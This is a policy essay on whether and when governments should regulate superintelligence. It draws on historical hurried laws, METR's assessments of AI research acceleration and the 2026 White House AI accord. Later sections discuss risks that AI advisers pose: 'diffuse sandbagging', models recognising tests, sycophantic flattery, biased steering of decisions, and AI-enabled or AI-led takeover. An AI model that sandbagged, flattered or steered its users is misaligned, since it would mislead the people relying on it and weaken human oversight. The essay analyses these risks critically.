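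Ball's best reply was that researchers can find out whether superintelligence is safe only by building at least large parts of it and studying them in a confined setting. Under a ban, only an officially approved group could do this, so the ban would create a monopoly, perhaps a global one, on the most powerful technology in the world. If nobody had approval, the scientific consensus needed to end the ban might never form. Ball's worst fear is tyranny, and he thinks licensing schemes make it more likely.

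Tegmark never answered the point about monopoly directly, but he had a good answer to the objection that nobody can define superintelligence well enough to ban it. He proposed that the law list unacceptable harms, such as the overthrow of the government, and require each company to convince independent experts that its system would not cause them. He compared this to nuclear power, where a company has to calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start building. Under this proposal, the legislature needs to know very little about the technology, because the company has to supply the knowledge. Companies could also continue their research until they reached a system they could not show to be safe.

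Ball doubted that anyone could supply it. He said aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for positive statements about a plane's parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine, rather than proof that the plane won't crash, and nobody knows what the equivalent statements about a completely general system would be. He also expected trade unions and other groups to use the regulator to block models that threatened jobs. He would hardly worry about a panel that voted only on whether a model was likely to take over the world, but he did not believe its remit would stay that narrow.

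Tegmark's main historical example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that he said had caused more than 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. It actually harmed roughly 10,000 children worldwide, very few of them American, and the correct version helps his case more. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept the drug off the American market because the manufacturer had not shown that it was safe, as required by a 1938 law written before thalidomide existed. Ball uses the FDA to show how rules lock in old assumptions, but its handling of thalidomide also shows that a rule about the burden of proof can work on a danger nobody foresaw.

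Ball put the chance that AI systems would take over the world and kill large numbers of people at around 0.01%, while Tegmark thought that without regulation the chance of people losing control was above 90%. They nearly agreed about timing, though. Ball expected standards for general AI models to develop from experience over the next decade or more, and he answered "Maybe. Yes." when Tegmark asked whether that might be after superintelligence.

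### When waiting worked

Ball's change of mind about Californian law is a good example of waiting that brought information in time. He told 80,000 Hours that he began writing about SB 1047 in February 2024, about a day after its text appeared, and called his first article "California's effort to strangle AI". Later amendments reduced his opposition but didn't end it. He disliked the compute threshold, thought the liability provisions premature, and was less sure than the bill's supporters about what the catastrophic risks would be.

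About a month after the last amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) to reason at length before answering. Ball tried it and concluded that superhuman mathematics or programming was close. In 2025 he supported SB 53, even though it kept a compute threshold. He thinks the state lost little by waiting, since no catastrophe happened that the first bill would have prevented, and the second bill caused much less of a fight.

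Besides the new model, Ball credits his change of position to conversations with the bill's supporters and developments unrelated to AI's abilities. Still, waiting worked as it is supposed to, because he had asked for better evidence and changed his position after it came.

One year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that waiting was safe, though. If the chance of a catastrophe had been 5%, waiting would have looked just as wise 19 times out of 20. Acting on the new information also took time. OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024, before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and he signed SB 53 more than a year later. To learn the truth "in time", a legislature has to learn it early enough to argue, draft and vote, which took about a year in this case.

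### How long the window may be

Recent evidence suggests that a year may be a large part of the time left. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), staff from the evaluator METR worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

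Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling overall progress would require researchers' work to speed up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. A model's abilities depend on the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the methods. If computing power grows at its usual rate, efficiency has to improve two to three times as fast as before to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and only labour speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Researchers also use up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra estimates, with great uncertainty, that labour has to speed up about ten times. Anthropic's staff had informally estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times.

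Ball had expected scarce computing power to slow automated research. But Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion.

The assessment abruptly changed some forecasters' minds. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the well-known AI 2027 scenario. They all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November.

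There are reasons to be cautious about METR's estimate of the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that the estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) stresses that METR has close ties to the industry and that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

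The forecasts have been unstable. In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change and slightly more confidence. The November revision followed. Mowshowitz, who thinks many people should have shortened their forecasts months earlier, still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He warns against plans that work only if the crucial events come in 2027, or only if they come later.

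These forecasts allow a rough guess at *q*. Suppose METR's assessment was all the evidence a legislature needed, and the legislature then took about a year to act, as California did. The law would come at the end of 2027. If Lifland and colleagues are right, there is a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top experts would already exist by then. For a rule that has to be in place before such AI exists, *q* would be between 0.35 and 0.65 at most. In the worked example, waiting with those odds could be better or worse than acting early if nobody could correct an early mistake. It would be worse if legislatures corrected half of the mistakes they discovered. On Mowshowitz's forecast, *q* could be higher.

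A short window would also make early mistakes harder to correct, since Congress took eight years to rewrite even the Atomic Energy Act. If a legislature can neither learn nor correct mistakes in time, the example only compares a guess worth 60 with a hurried rule worth 20, and the result depends entirely on whether those numbers are realistic.

Information may also become harder to get as progress speeds up. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the models that Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published this almost four months later, after being given access that few outsiders have ever had. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026)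 that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

For superintelligence, *q* varies from fact to fact, because some facts come much earlier than others. Legislators could learn fairly soon how much AI is speeding up research, since the companies already collect the figures. They are much less likely to learn in time whether people can control a superintelligence, because on Ball's own account somebody would first have to build large parts of one. AI systems could improve those odds if they help to answer the question sooner.

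## Are rules made under pressure worse?

People who want rules for superintelligence settled early can argue that legislators who write them after a disaster will know little more than today's legislators and will work in worse conditions. This argument doesn't require today's legislators to know enough to write the rules well. An accident reveals that something went wrong, but investigators may need years to find out why, and voters want a response within weeks. Committees skip hearings, members get the text on the morning of the vote, and anyone who asks for more time seems indifferent to the victims. The resulting law is about as hard to repeal as any other.

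Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicts that the US government will suddenly take over the development of transformative AI, perhaps in 2027 or 2028, and run it like the Manhattan Project. In discussing this prediction, Winter and Bullock compare a government making rules under pressure to a student pulling an all-nighter before an exam. They doubt Aschenbrenner's dates, but think that even this project would go better if the government had prepared for it. They also expect a well-informed government to be less heavy-handed in an emergency.

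The argument is weaker if the facts and the political will that a crisis brings make up for the haste.

### Two laws from 2001

On September 14, 2001, three days after the attacks on New York and Washington, Congress authorised the president to use force against those who had planned, committed or aided the attacks, and anyone who had harboured them. The Senate voted 98 to 0 and the House 420 to 1. The central sentence is 60 words long, names no enemy or country, and has no end date. Barbara Lee, who cast the only vote against the authorisation, soon called it a blank check.

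Later administrations used those gaps to apply the law to "associated forces" of al-Qaeda, a phrase it does not contain. In 2014 the Obama administration applied it to the Islamic State, which grew out of a group founded after the attacks and which al-Qaeda had publicly disowned that February. By 2021 the government had relied on the law for counterterrorism operations in 22 countries, according to a count by Stephanie Savell of Brown University's Costs of War project. In December 2025 Congress repealed its 1991 and 2002 authorisations for war in Iraq but left this one in force.

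Haste explains some of this, since a few weeks of hearings would probably have raised the question of an end date. But congressional leaders still refused the first White House draft within two days, because it would have let the president pre-empt any future terrorism or aggression against the United States. And the three days of drafting don't explain why legislators left the text alone for two decades after seeing how presidents were using it.

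Congress took longer over the PATRIOT Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers. President Bush signed it on October 26, 45 days after the attacks. The House Judiciary Committee had approved a more cautious bill 36 to 0, but House leaders replaced it overnight with a text that few members had time to read. To reassure doubters, Congress set 16 of the surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005.

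In March 2006 Congress made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent. It kept renewing the other two, which covered orders for business records and wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone. Those two lapsed in March 2020, along with a related provision from 2004, because the House, the Senate and the president could not agree on terms.

The provision on business records became notorious in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans in bulk. A federal oversight board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation. Congress ended bulk collection in June 2015, when the provision was due to expire again and members had to vote on its future.

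The secret court that approved the bulk collection relied on wording about records "relevant" to an investigation. Congress had added that wording in 2006 to tighten the provision, after having more than four years to think about it. So although the case seems to be exactly what critics of hurried laws fear, the wording that caused the trouble was not written in a hurry.

### Should laws passed after a crisis expire?

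Legal scholars have studied hurried laws most closely in finance, where Congress tends to act after crashes and frauds. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, and in June 2002 the telephone company WorldCom admitted to an enormous accounting fraud. Thirty-five days later, President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the rules for auditors and company directors. The House had passed the final version by 423 votes to 3 and the Senate by 99 to 0.

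In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), the Yale law professor Roberta Romano attacked the law, including its ban on accounting firms selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. She reviewed about two dozen studies and found that most showed no link between such consulting and poor audits. Congress had paid this research almost no attention. Reformers had been promoting the ban for years, and the scandals gave them a chance to get it enacted.

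The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also underestimated the cost of a section that made companies test their internal financial controls. It expected the average company to spend $91,000 a year. In a 2005 survey of 217 mostly large companies, the average first-year cost was about $4.4 million, though this included auditors' fees that the SEC had left out. In *Regulating in the Dark* (2012), Romano proposed that financial laws passed in a crisis should expire after a few years unless Congress, by then better informed, passes them again.

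John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, replied in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that such laws can pass only after a crisis. In quiet times banks and accountants are well organised and investors are not, so reform bills fail however strong the evidence for them. A crash makes millions of people care, but they soon lose interest, and lobbyists weaken the law while agencies are still working out the details. Coffee calls this cycle the "regulatory sine curve". If the law expired a few years after the crash, Congress would have to vote on it again just when the lobbyists were strongest.

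The history of the consulting ban fits Coffee's account of the politics. In 2000 the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, proposed a similar ban, but the large accounting firms lobbied Congress against it and he settled for a weaker rule. That same year Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work for the company. By 2002 the proposal had already been written and debated, so it lacked only the votes. But this doesn't show that the ban improved audits, and Romano had the better evidence on that question.

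Romano is mostly worried about ignorance and Coffee about power. Both could be right, because a rule can be badly informed and still be impossible to pass at any other time. If AI follows the same pattern, nobody will be able to choose when Congress acts, but researchers can still do the relevant studies beforehand.

### What experiments show about time pressure

No experiment has assigned two similar legislatures to write the same law, one in three days and the other in three years. The nearest evidence on whether time pressure makes rules worse comes from studies of doctors, chess players and drug regulators.

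ALQahtani and colleagues (2016), in *Does Time Pressure Have a Negative Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy?*, asked 42 hospital residents to diagnose eight written cases. They randomly chose 23 of the residents and told them after each case that they were behind schedule. These residents spent about a third less time per case than the others and made 37% more errors, scoring 0.33 for accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.51 for the others.

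Working quickly is not always so harmful. In *The Etiology of Diagnostic Errors* (2014), Norman and colleagues gave about 200 Canadian residents 20 cases each. They told one group to work quickly and the other to be careful and thorough. The quick group took 69 seconds per case instead of 89, and both groups got about 45% right. The difference between the studies may be due to the larger cut in time in the other study, or to the stress of being told repeatedly that one is late, and a legislature would face both after a disaster.

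Experts also do somewhat worse in a hurry. Chabris and Hearst (2003) used a computer to find blunders in grandmasters' chess games, and counted about five per thousand moves in slow games and about seven in rapid ones. Grandmasters can play well at speed because they recognise positions similar to ones they have seen many times, but nobody will have that kind of experience with superintelligence.

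The most relevant study is probably one of the US Food and Drug Administration, which has had deadlines for reviewing new drugs since 1992. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that the agency approved an unusually large number of drugs in the last two months before the deadline. The odds that companies later withdrew one of these drugs for safety reasons were about 5.5 times as high as for other drugs. The estimate is very imprecise, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 28, and FDA staff disputed the data. A 2012 analysis by Carpenter and other colleagues still found more safety problems among drugs approved just before the deadline, but some of these drugs may have been difficult cases that took longer to review.

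*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes Robert F. Kennedy, who thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been riskier in the Cuban missile crisis. But this is the testimony of a participant with a reputation to protect, and the historian Sheldon Stern has shown from secret recordings of the meetings that Robert Kennedy was more hawkish than his memoir suggests.

But the recordings support him on this point. On October 16, the first day, President Kennedy said the United States would certainly take out the missiles. He chose a naval blockade instead only after several days of argument. The Americans did not know that the Soviet forces in Cuba had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion. Nobody can know what would have followed an air strike, but the extra days clearly changed the decision.

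The end of the crisis is a better example for the other side. On the evening of October 27, the president and a few advisers agreed within hours to offer the secret withdrawal of American missiles from Turkey, but his advisers had been discussing those missiles for more than a week.

### Haste with and without preparation

A hurried rule is less worrying if people have done much of the work before the crisis. Arriaga and colleagues tested this with operating-room staff in *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (2013). They put 17 teams through 106 simulated emergencies, such as a patient's heart stopping during surgery. Each team had written checklists for some of the emergencies and worked from memory in the others. The teams missed 6% of the life-saving steps with the checklists and 23% without them. They had to act equally fast either way, so the difference was due to the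 preparation.

The people who wrote the checklists already knew what to do when a heart stops. Banking crises are a harder test, because governments have to act overnight and don't know which banks will survive.

By March 1933 frightened Americans were emptying their bank accounts, and most states had closed or restricted their banks. Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act in one day, March 9. The House debated it for about 40 minutes, with hardly any copies of the bill available. But officials from the outgoing Hoover administration and a lawyer at the Federal Reserve had been working on the plan for weeks or longer. The act let the government reopen sound banks first, appoint managers for doubtful ones, and supply enough currency to meet withdrawals. Banks began to reopen four days after it passed, and within two weeks people had brought back more than half of the cash they had hoarded,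 according to the economist William Silber.

Ireland faced a similar run in September 2008. In one night, ministers decided to guarantee almost all the debts of six banks, a sum about twice the country's annual output. Officials had drafted a law for nationalising a bank, but they had no special procedure for winding one up. They believed the banks were basically solvent and did not know how bad the banks' property loans were. The state eventually put about €64 billion into them and needed an international rescue in 2010. That year Patrick Honohan, the governor of the central bank, concluded that Ireland had needed some broad guarantee, but that this one covered too much, including existing long-term bonds, and left the government with fewer ways to make investors share the losses.

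The United States and Ireland differed in more than preparation. Ireland, unlike the United States, did not control its own currency, and most of the Irish losses came from loans that banks had made before the guarantee. Still, the Irish government mainly lacked information about the banks. A finished bill would not have helped much without that information, which the government could have gathered in calmer years.

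Even the American law had a lasting side effect, because it amended a wartime statute to let presidents control financial transactions in any national emergency they declared. President Johnson used this power in 1968 to restrict investment abroad, which had nothing to do with bank runs. Congress did not limit the statute to wartime again until 1977. The officials had prepared well for the banking crisis, but nobody had time to consider what else the law's wording allowed.

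Earlier drafts can help countries agree quickly too. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union did not tell its neighbours, and Sweden detected the radiation itself. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect other states. They could agree this quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on the same subject the year before. The accident gave governments the will to turn the guidelines into obligations, which fits Coffee's argument, and experts had worked out much of the content before it happened.

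But an old draft may be no better informed than a new one. Much of the PATRIOT Act came from powers the Justice Department had wanted before the September 11 attacks and Congress had not granted. The department had prepared for its own purposes, and legislators had no time to find out whether the powers were relevant to the attacks. Whoever has a text ready in an emergency has a large advantage, so it matters who wrote it and whether opponents have had a chance to criticise it.

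### AI rules in the autumn of 2026

In September 2026 several leaders of AI companies called for regulation, and news spread that AI models had hacked into outside computer systems. The hacks were much less serious than the attacks of 2001, but politicians felt pressure to respond. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until Congress passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

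The main American response came together in about a week. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, began thinking about an agreement during a White House state dinner. He then drafted it, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

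The accord is one page long and calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities, let outsiders evaluate the models, and have an independent board committee review the results. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball noted that nobody had announced a way to enforce it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

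These ideas predated the accord. Dean Ball had been arguing for independent verification since at least 2025. In April 2026 Winter and Bullock described audits as the natural next step after reporting rules, and said some leading AI companies had asked for them. The accord contained no dates, but the companies and the White House added some on December 3, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

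Each company therefore must hire its auditor a month before it needs the standards that the auditor would presumably check. This may be harmless, since the auditor could help improve the standards, but an auditor that advises the company paying it is in roughly the position Arthur Andersen was in at Enron. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. Nobody can judge the accord until an auditor finds a serious problem with a valuable model and the company has to decide what to do about it.

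On the day the companies signed, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill that did not yet have a number. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board with enforceable standards and required developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Senator Ted Cruz blocked it, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He said Congress must not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner", and that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority.

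Cruz reasonably objected to the procedure, because Warner wanted the bill passed immediately by unanimous consent. But the alternative that day was an agreement that one of the regulated companies had drafted within a week. Cruz was also working on a bill about catastrophic risks with senators from both parties, and *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) had reported two weeks earlier that bipartisan talks were under way. If those talks continue, Congress will have a better text than Warner's to use in an emergency. Hurried rules usually begin with the kind of plan Senator Brian Schatz described to reporters, that the Senate should come back to Washington and "deal with it" if AI caused a catastrophe before the November election.

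Johnson gave a reason to doubt that preparation stays useful. A House task force published a long report on AI policy in December 2024, and he described its principles and legislative solutions as "rendered obsolete" by technical progress and the difficulty of reaching a consensus. If he was right, a careful plan became outdated in less than two years. But Johnson did not want to pass new rules, which gave him a motive to dismiss the old plan, and lack of consensus is a political obstacle that better knowledge of AI would not necessarily remove.

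California is the clearest case of officials acting in haste on a rule prepared in advance. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that on September 18 Governor Newsom signed an order to speed up an existing state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. The legislature had already settled the law's content, so the alarm in September affected only the timetable. It is too early to know whether officials will still have enough time to find competent overseers.

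Sanders and Casar announced their proposed ban on superintelligence early in September and published the bill on the 23rd. The bill would require developers to submit their plans before building advanced AI and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People had proposed pauses and licences of this kind for years. The definitions are the bill's weakest part, as the trouble over precursor traits shows. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". The bill is unlikely to pass now, but a frightened Congress might well pass it after a disaster, so even people who oppose the ban have reason to correct its definitions.

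The United Nations has set itself a slower pace. On November 23, at the end of a summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a framework within a year for managing the risks of AI, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council to build on two existing bodies, a scientific panel that gives every country the same evidence and a forum where all countries can discuss AI governance (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

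Governments have therefore prepared places to study and negotiate but have not agreed on what the framework should contain. The Chernobyl convention suggests that a year could be enough for a narrow agreement on reporting serious accidents and near misses, which Guterres also wants. Common safety standards and independent oversight would be much harder to agree on. The 1986 negotiators had guidelines to start from and the cooperation of the Soviet Union, where the accident had happened. The United States is home to most of the leading AI companies, and in September 2026 President Trump told the General Assembly that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

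## Could the decisions wait until AI can advise on them?

The best reason for governments to leave the hard questions about superintelligence until later is that they will then be able to consult AI systems far more capable than any human expert. With such good advice, even a hurried rule may turn out well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares the situation to drug discovery. If AI is about to transform the search for new drugs, a chemist who spends this year looking for candidates by hand can help only the patients who need treatment before the new methods arrive. After that, the chemist's findings will be a tiny part of the total.

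The growth figures that MacAskill and Moorhouse use strengthen this argument. Suppose AI research effort matches that of all human researchers and then grows 25-fold a year. One year later, AI systems could do in about two weeks what the world's human researchers do in a year. Even a small share of that effort, spent on designing institutions, would produce far more than any working group could in 2026.

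A sceptic can also argue that only alignment, which means making superintelligence pursue the goals its developers intend, needs work in advance. On this view, if alignment fails, the superintelligence will take over and no rule about sharing its profits will matter. If alignment succeeds, people can ask the superintelligence how to share them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. Besides nanotechnology, they would mostly postpone dealing with technologies that reshape people's preferences, such as a brain implant that a believer could use to make doubt almost impossible. They expect these technologies to arrive late, but would still like a few people to become experts on them.

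### Problems that will not wait

Waiting for a better method makes sense in the drug analogy because the disease will still be there when the method arrives, but somebody may settle a political problem before good advice on it arrives.

For example, a general or the head of an AI company might use AI of only intermediate ability to take complete control of a country. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arise before the danger of AI taking over by itself, because a takeover is easier with help from people who already have some power. The new rulers would control any later superintelligence, so nobody else could ask it to restore the constitution.

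AI may also distort public debate before it can help with governance. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss political issues with almost 77,000 people. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

Sometimes the chance to deal with a problem comes before the problem itself. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, and these may influence how large a drone army each country builds. A superintelligence might later work out the ideal limit on such armies, but a state that already depended on its drone army would be reluctant to accept that limit. Some bargains must also be made early, because rivals will sign them only while neither knows who will win.

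Work on other decisions has to start early because people are slow. AI might draft a treaty in a minute, but dozens of parliaments would still have to ratify it. Most of the senators Americans elected in November 2026 will serve until January 2033. If superintelligence comes within a few years, voters have already chosen some of the people who will receive its advice, and they may not have time to learn enough to use that advice well.

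Politicians may not want impartial advice from AI. They can already consult impartial experts but, as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, choose advisers largely for loyalty, personal acquaintance and shared ideology. AI could make this worse by flattering them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, and that participants trusted the flattering models more.

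Officials who want good AI advice may not be able to get it. In 2025, British and American civil servants who worked on sensitive subjects could not easily use the best publicly available models. The leaders of an AI company might also keep their strongest model to themselves, which would give them much better advice than the people they negotiate with.

These arguments show that waiting does harm for some problems, but not that anyone can solve those problems well today. A 2026 limit on drones might rest on as poor a guess as California's cost threshold did. The arguments give more support to getting AI advice sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest collecting data and preparing well-defined questions for AI systems now, because advice that comes a few months earlier might come before the problem does.

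### How good is the advice so far?

AI advice already helps people make forecasts. Schoenegger and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 people six questions about future events. Some could consult a language model instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Others could consult one instructed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen. A control group used a weaker model that offered no forecasts.

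Both of the stronger models improved accuracy by roughly a quarter compared with the control group. When the researchers left out one unusual question, the good adviser improved accuracy by 41% and the bad adviser by 29%. A government that checked only whether its forecasts had improved would still have approved both advisers.

AI systems have also been catching up with the best human forecasters. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters had an average error of 0.081 on its ForecastBench test, against 0.101 for the best model. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25. The institute projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026. But a good record on elections and share prices, where forecasts can be checked within months, is weak evidence that AI could predict how a world with superintelligence would work.

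Fisher and colleagues tested something closer to policy advice in *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025). They had roughly 300 Democrats and Republicans act as mayor and divide money among services such as schools and public safety. Participants who talked to a model that the researchers had instructed to lean left or right tended to move their budgets in the model's direction, even when it leaned away from their own party. Real mayors might resist better because they know more about budgets and have staff to argue with, but they would also be dealing with far more capable models.

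### Trusting the adviser

The sceptic's dilemma assumes that people will know whether they have an aligned superintelligence. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. The previous rating was "very low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR staff reviewed this part of the report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes their review as "relatively lightweight". They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

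METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and it was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. This assessment is reassuring about last summer's models, but it does not support waiting for advisers far more capable than people, because METR's main reason would not apply to them.

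An AI adviser could do a lot of damage without seizing power. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separately discusses "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model quietly underperforms across many tasks. If a model did this when advising on policy, each answer might be only slightly worse than it could have been. People who knew less than the model would struggle to notice, even if all the errors favoured the same outcome. Anthropic also concedes that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. That review may well have caught mistakes, but it cannot settle whether to trust Claude.

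Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether more powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on the tests. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, called most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones.

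People need less trust when they can check the advice. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The first version of the proof ran to 17 million lines, too many for anyone to read, but mathematicians could accept it because a computer had checked every step. No computer can check a constitution like this. People can ask rival models to criticise it, which would probably expose many errors, but not errors that all the models share.

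### The dispute over handing over decisions

Days after that proof, AI leaders argued in public about whether people should let AI decide at all. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and often should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They think refusing to do so becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters better than any person. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they think people ought to use if statistics show they are safer.

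The article quoted Amodei as saying that in safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. It also quoted his view that people will often "want to stay in charge", even if this leads to worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson said that he had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

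Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He said he opposes letting AI govern but often favours letting it complete a task, such as designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed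 his earlier remarks.

The executives disagree less than the quarrel suggests, since all of them say people should stay in charge. Amodei's distinction is sensible but hard to apply to intermediate cases. In a 2024 essay he imagined, as one possible future, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. He added that their judgement could derive from human values, but AI systems that decide who gets what would still be doing a large part of governing.

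Many people in the industry expect a handover to AI without wanting one. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes someone building AI at a large company who said it was "not my preferred outcome" but could see no other. Dean Ball calls this expectation the "silent consensus", and told a Harvard audience in October that he despised it, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He thinks people who hold it overestimate how quickly AI will displace people. Yet Ball, who has argued against early rules, predicted in the same lecture that much of the governance of advanced AI would be "built in a state of crisis". AI advisers might be plentiful by then, but ministers would have little time to question them.

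Control could pass to AI without anyone deciding that it should. Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026) presents the law professor Thomas A. Smith's argument that it is often rational to follow advice that is reliably better than one's own judgement, but that people who do so throughout a career may lose the abilities that human control depends on. The loss is more likely where an institution requires people to give reasons only when they depart from a recommendation. A minister who follows the AI and fails can blame the AI, while one who overrules it and fails may have to resign. After ten years of this, few ministers would overrule the AI or know how to.

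### Facts, values and the right to decide

Good advice does not give the adviser a right to be obeyed. The philosopher David Estlund calls the assumption that it does the "expert/boss fallacy". Rost (2026) applies this and other ideas from political theory to a superintelligence that holds limited authority over people, in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. John Rawls held that power is legitimate only if those who use it can justify it by reasons accessible to all citizens. A system whose reasoning nobody can follow would fail this test even if its policies were excellent.

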